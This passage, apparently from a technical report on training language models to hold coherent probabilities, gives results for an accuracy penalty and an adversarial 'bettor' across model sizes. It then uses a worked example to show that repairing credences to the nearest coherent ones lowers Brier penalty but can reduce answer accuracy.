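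| Training | Exploitability on denials | Profit across formats | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% |
| Facts and accuracy penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 | Not reported |
| Facts, accuracy penalty and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% |

The accuracy penalty alone helped with denials because it taught the model the right answer to both the claim and its denial. It didn't help with changes of format, where the improvement came from the bettor. The trained model also became more coherent on chains of comparisons, which the bettor had never used. A similar experiment on another model, Phi-3.5, had much the same results, and most of the gain carried over to a new way of phrasing denials.

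At 7 billion parameters, the results were mixed. Exploitability on denials fell from 0.118 to zero, but profit across formats fell by a factor of 1.9, just short of the preset target of 2. One of the four runs dropped to 51% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the stability standard. Four further runs with different penalty weights avoided collapse, which is encouraging, but four runs are too few to be sure the change reliably prevents collapse.

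### Why repairing credences may not improve answers

Instead of training a model, one can move its credences to the nearest coherent ones. This always lowers the total Brier penalty in every world counted, but yes-or-no answers depend only on which side of 0.5 a credence falls. Suppose a model has credences of 0.6 and 0.2 in two wordings of one claim. The nearest coherent pair is 0.4 and 0.4:

| Credences | Penalty if true | Right answers if true | Penalty if false | Right answers if false |
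|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.80 | 1 of 2 | 0.40 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.72 | 0 of 2 | 0.32 | 2 of 2 |

The repair lowers the penalty by 0.08 whether or not the claim is true, but if it is true, the model loses its only right answer. When two answers conflict, the repair makes both agree with the one further from 0.5, so accuracy improves only if the more confident answer is usually right. Dragonevskiy found that this repair raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on claims and their denials but lowered it by 3.3 points on paraphrases.

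Paleka and colleagues tried a similar repair on forecasts, generating related questions and adjusting the answers to be consistent. This adjustment made GPT-4o mini more coherent on the checks it used, but didn't reliably improve results on other checks or the forecasts themselves. Training for accuracy may generalize better. Andrews cites 2025 work by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on forecast outcomes also reduced its violations of these checks, although the training didn't target coherence.
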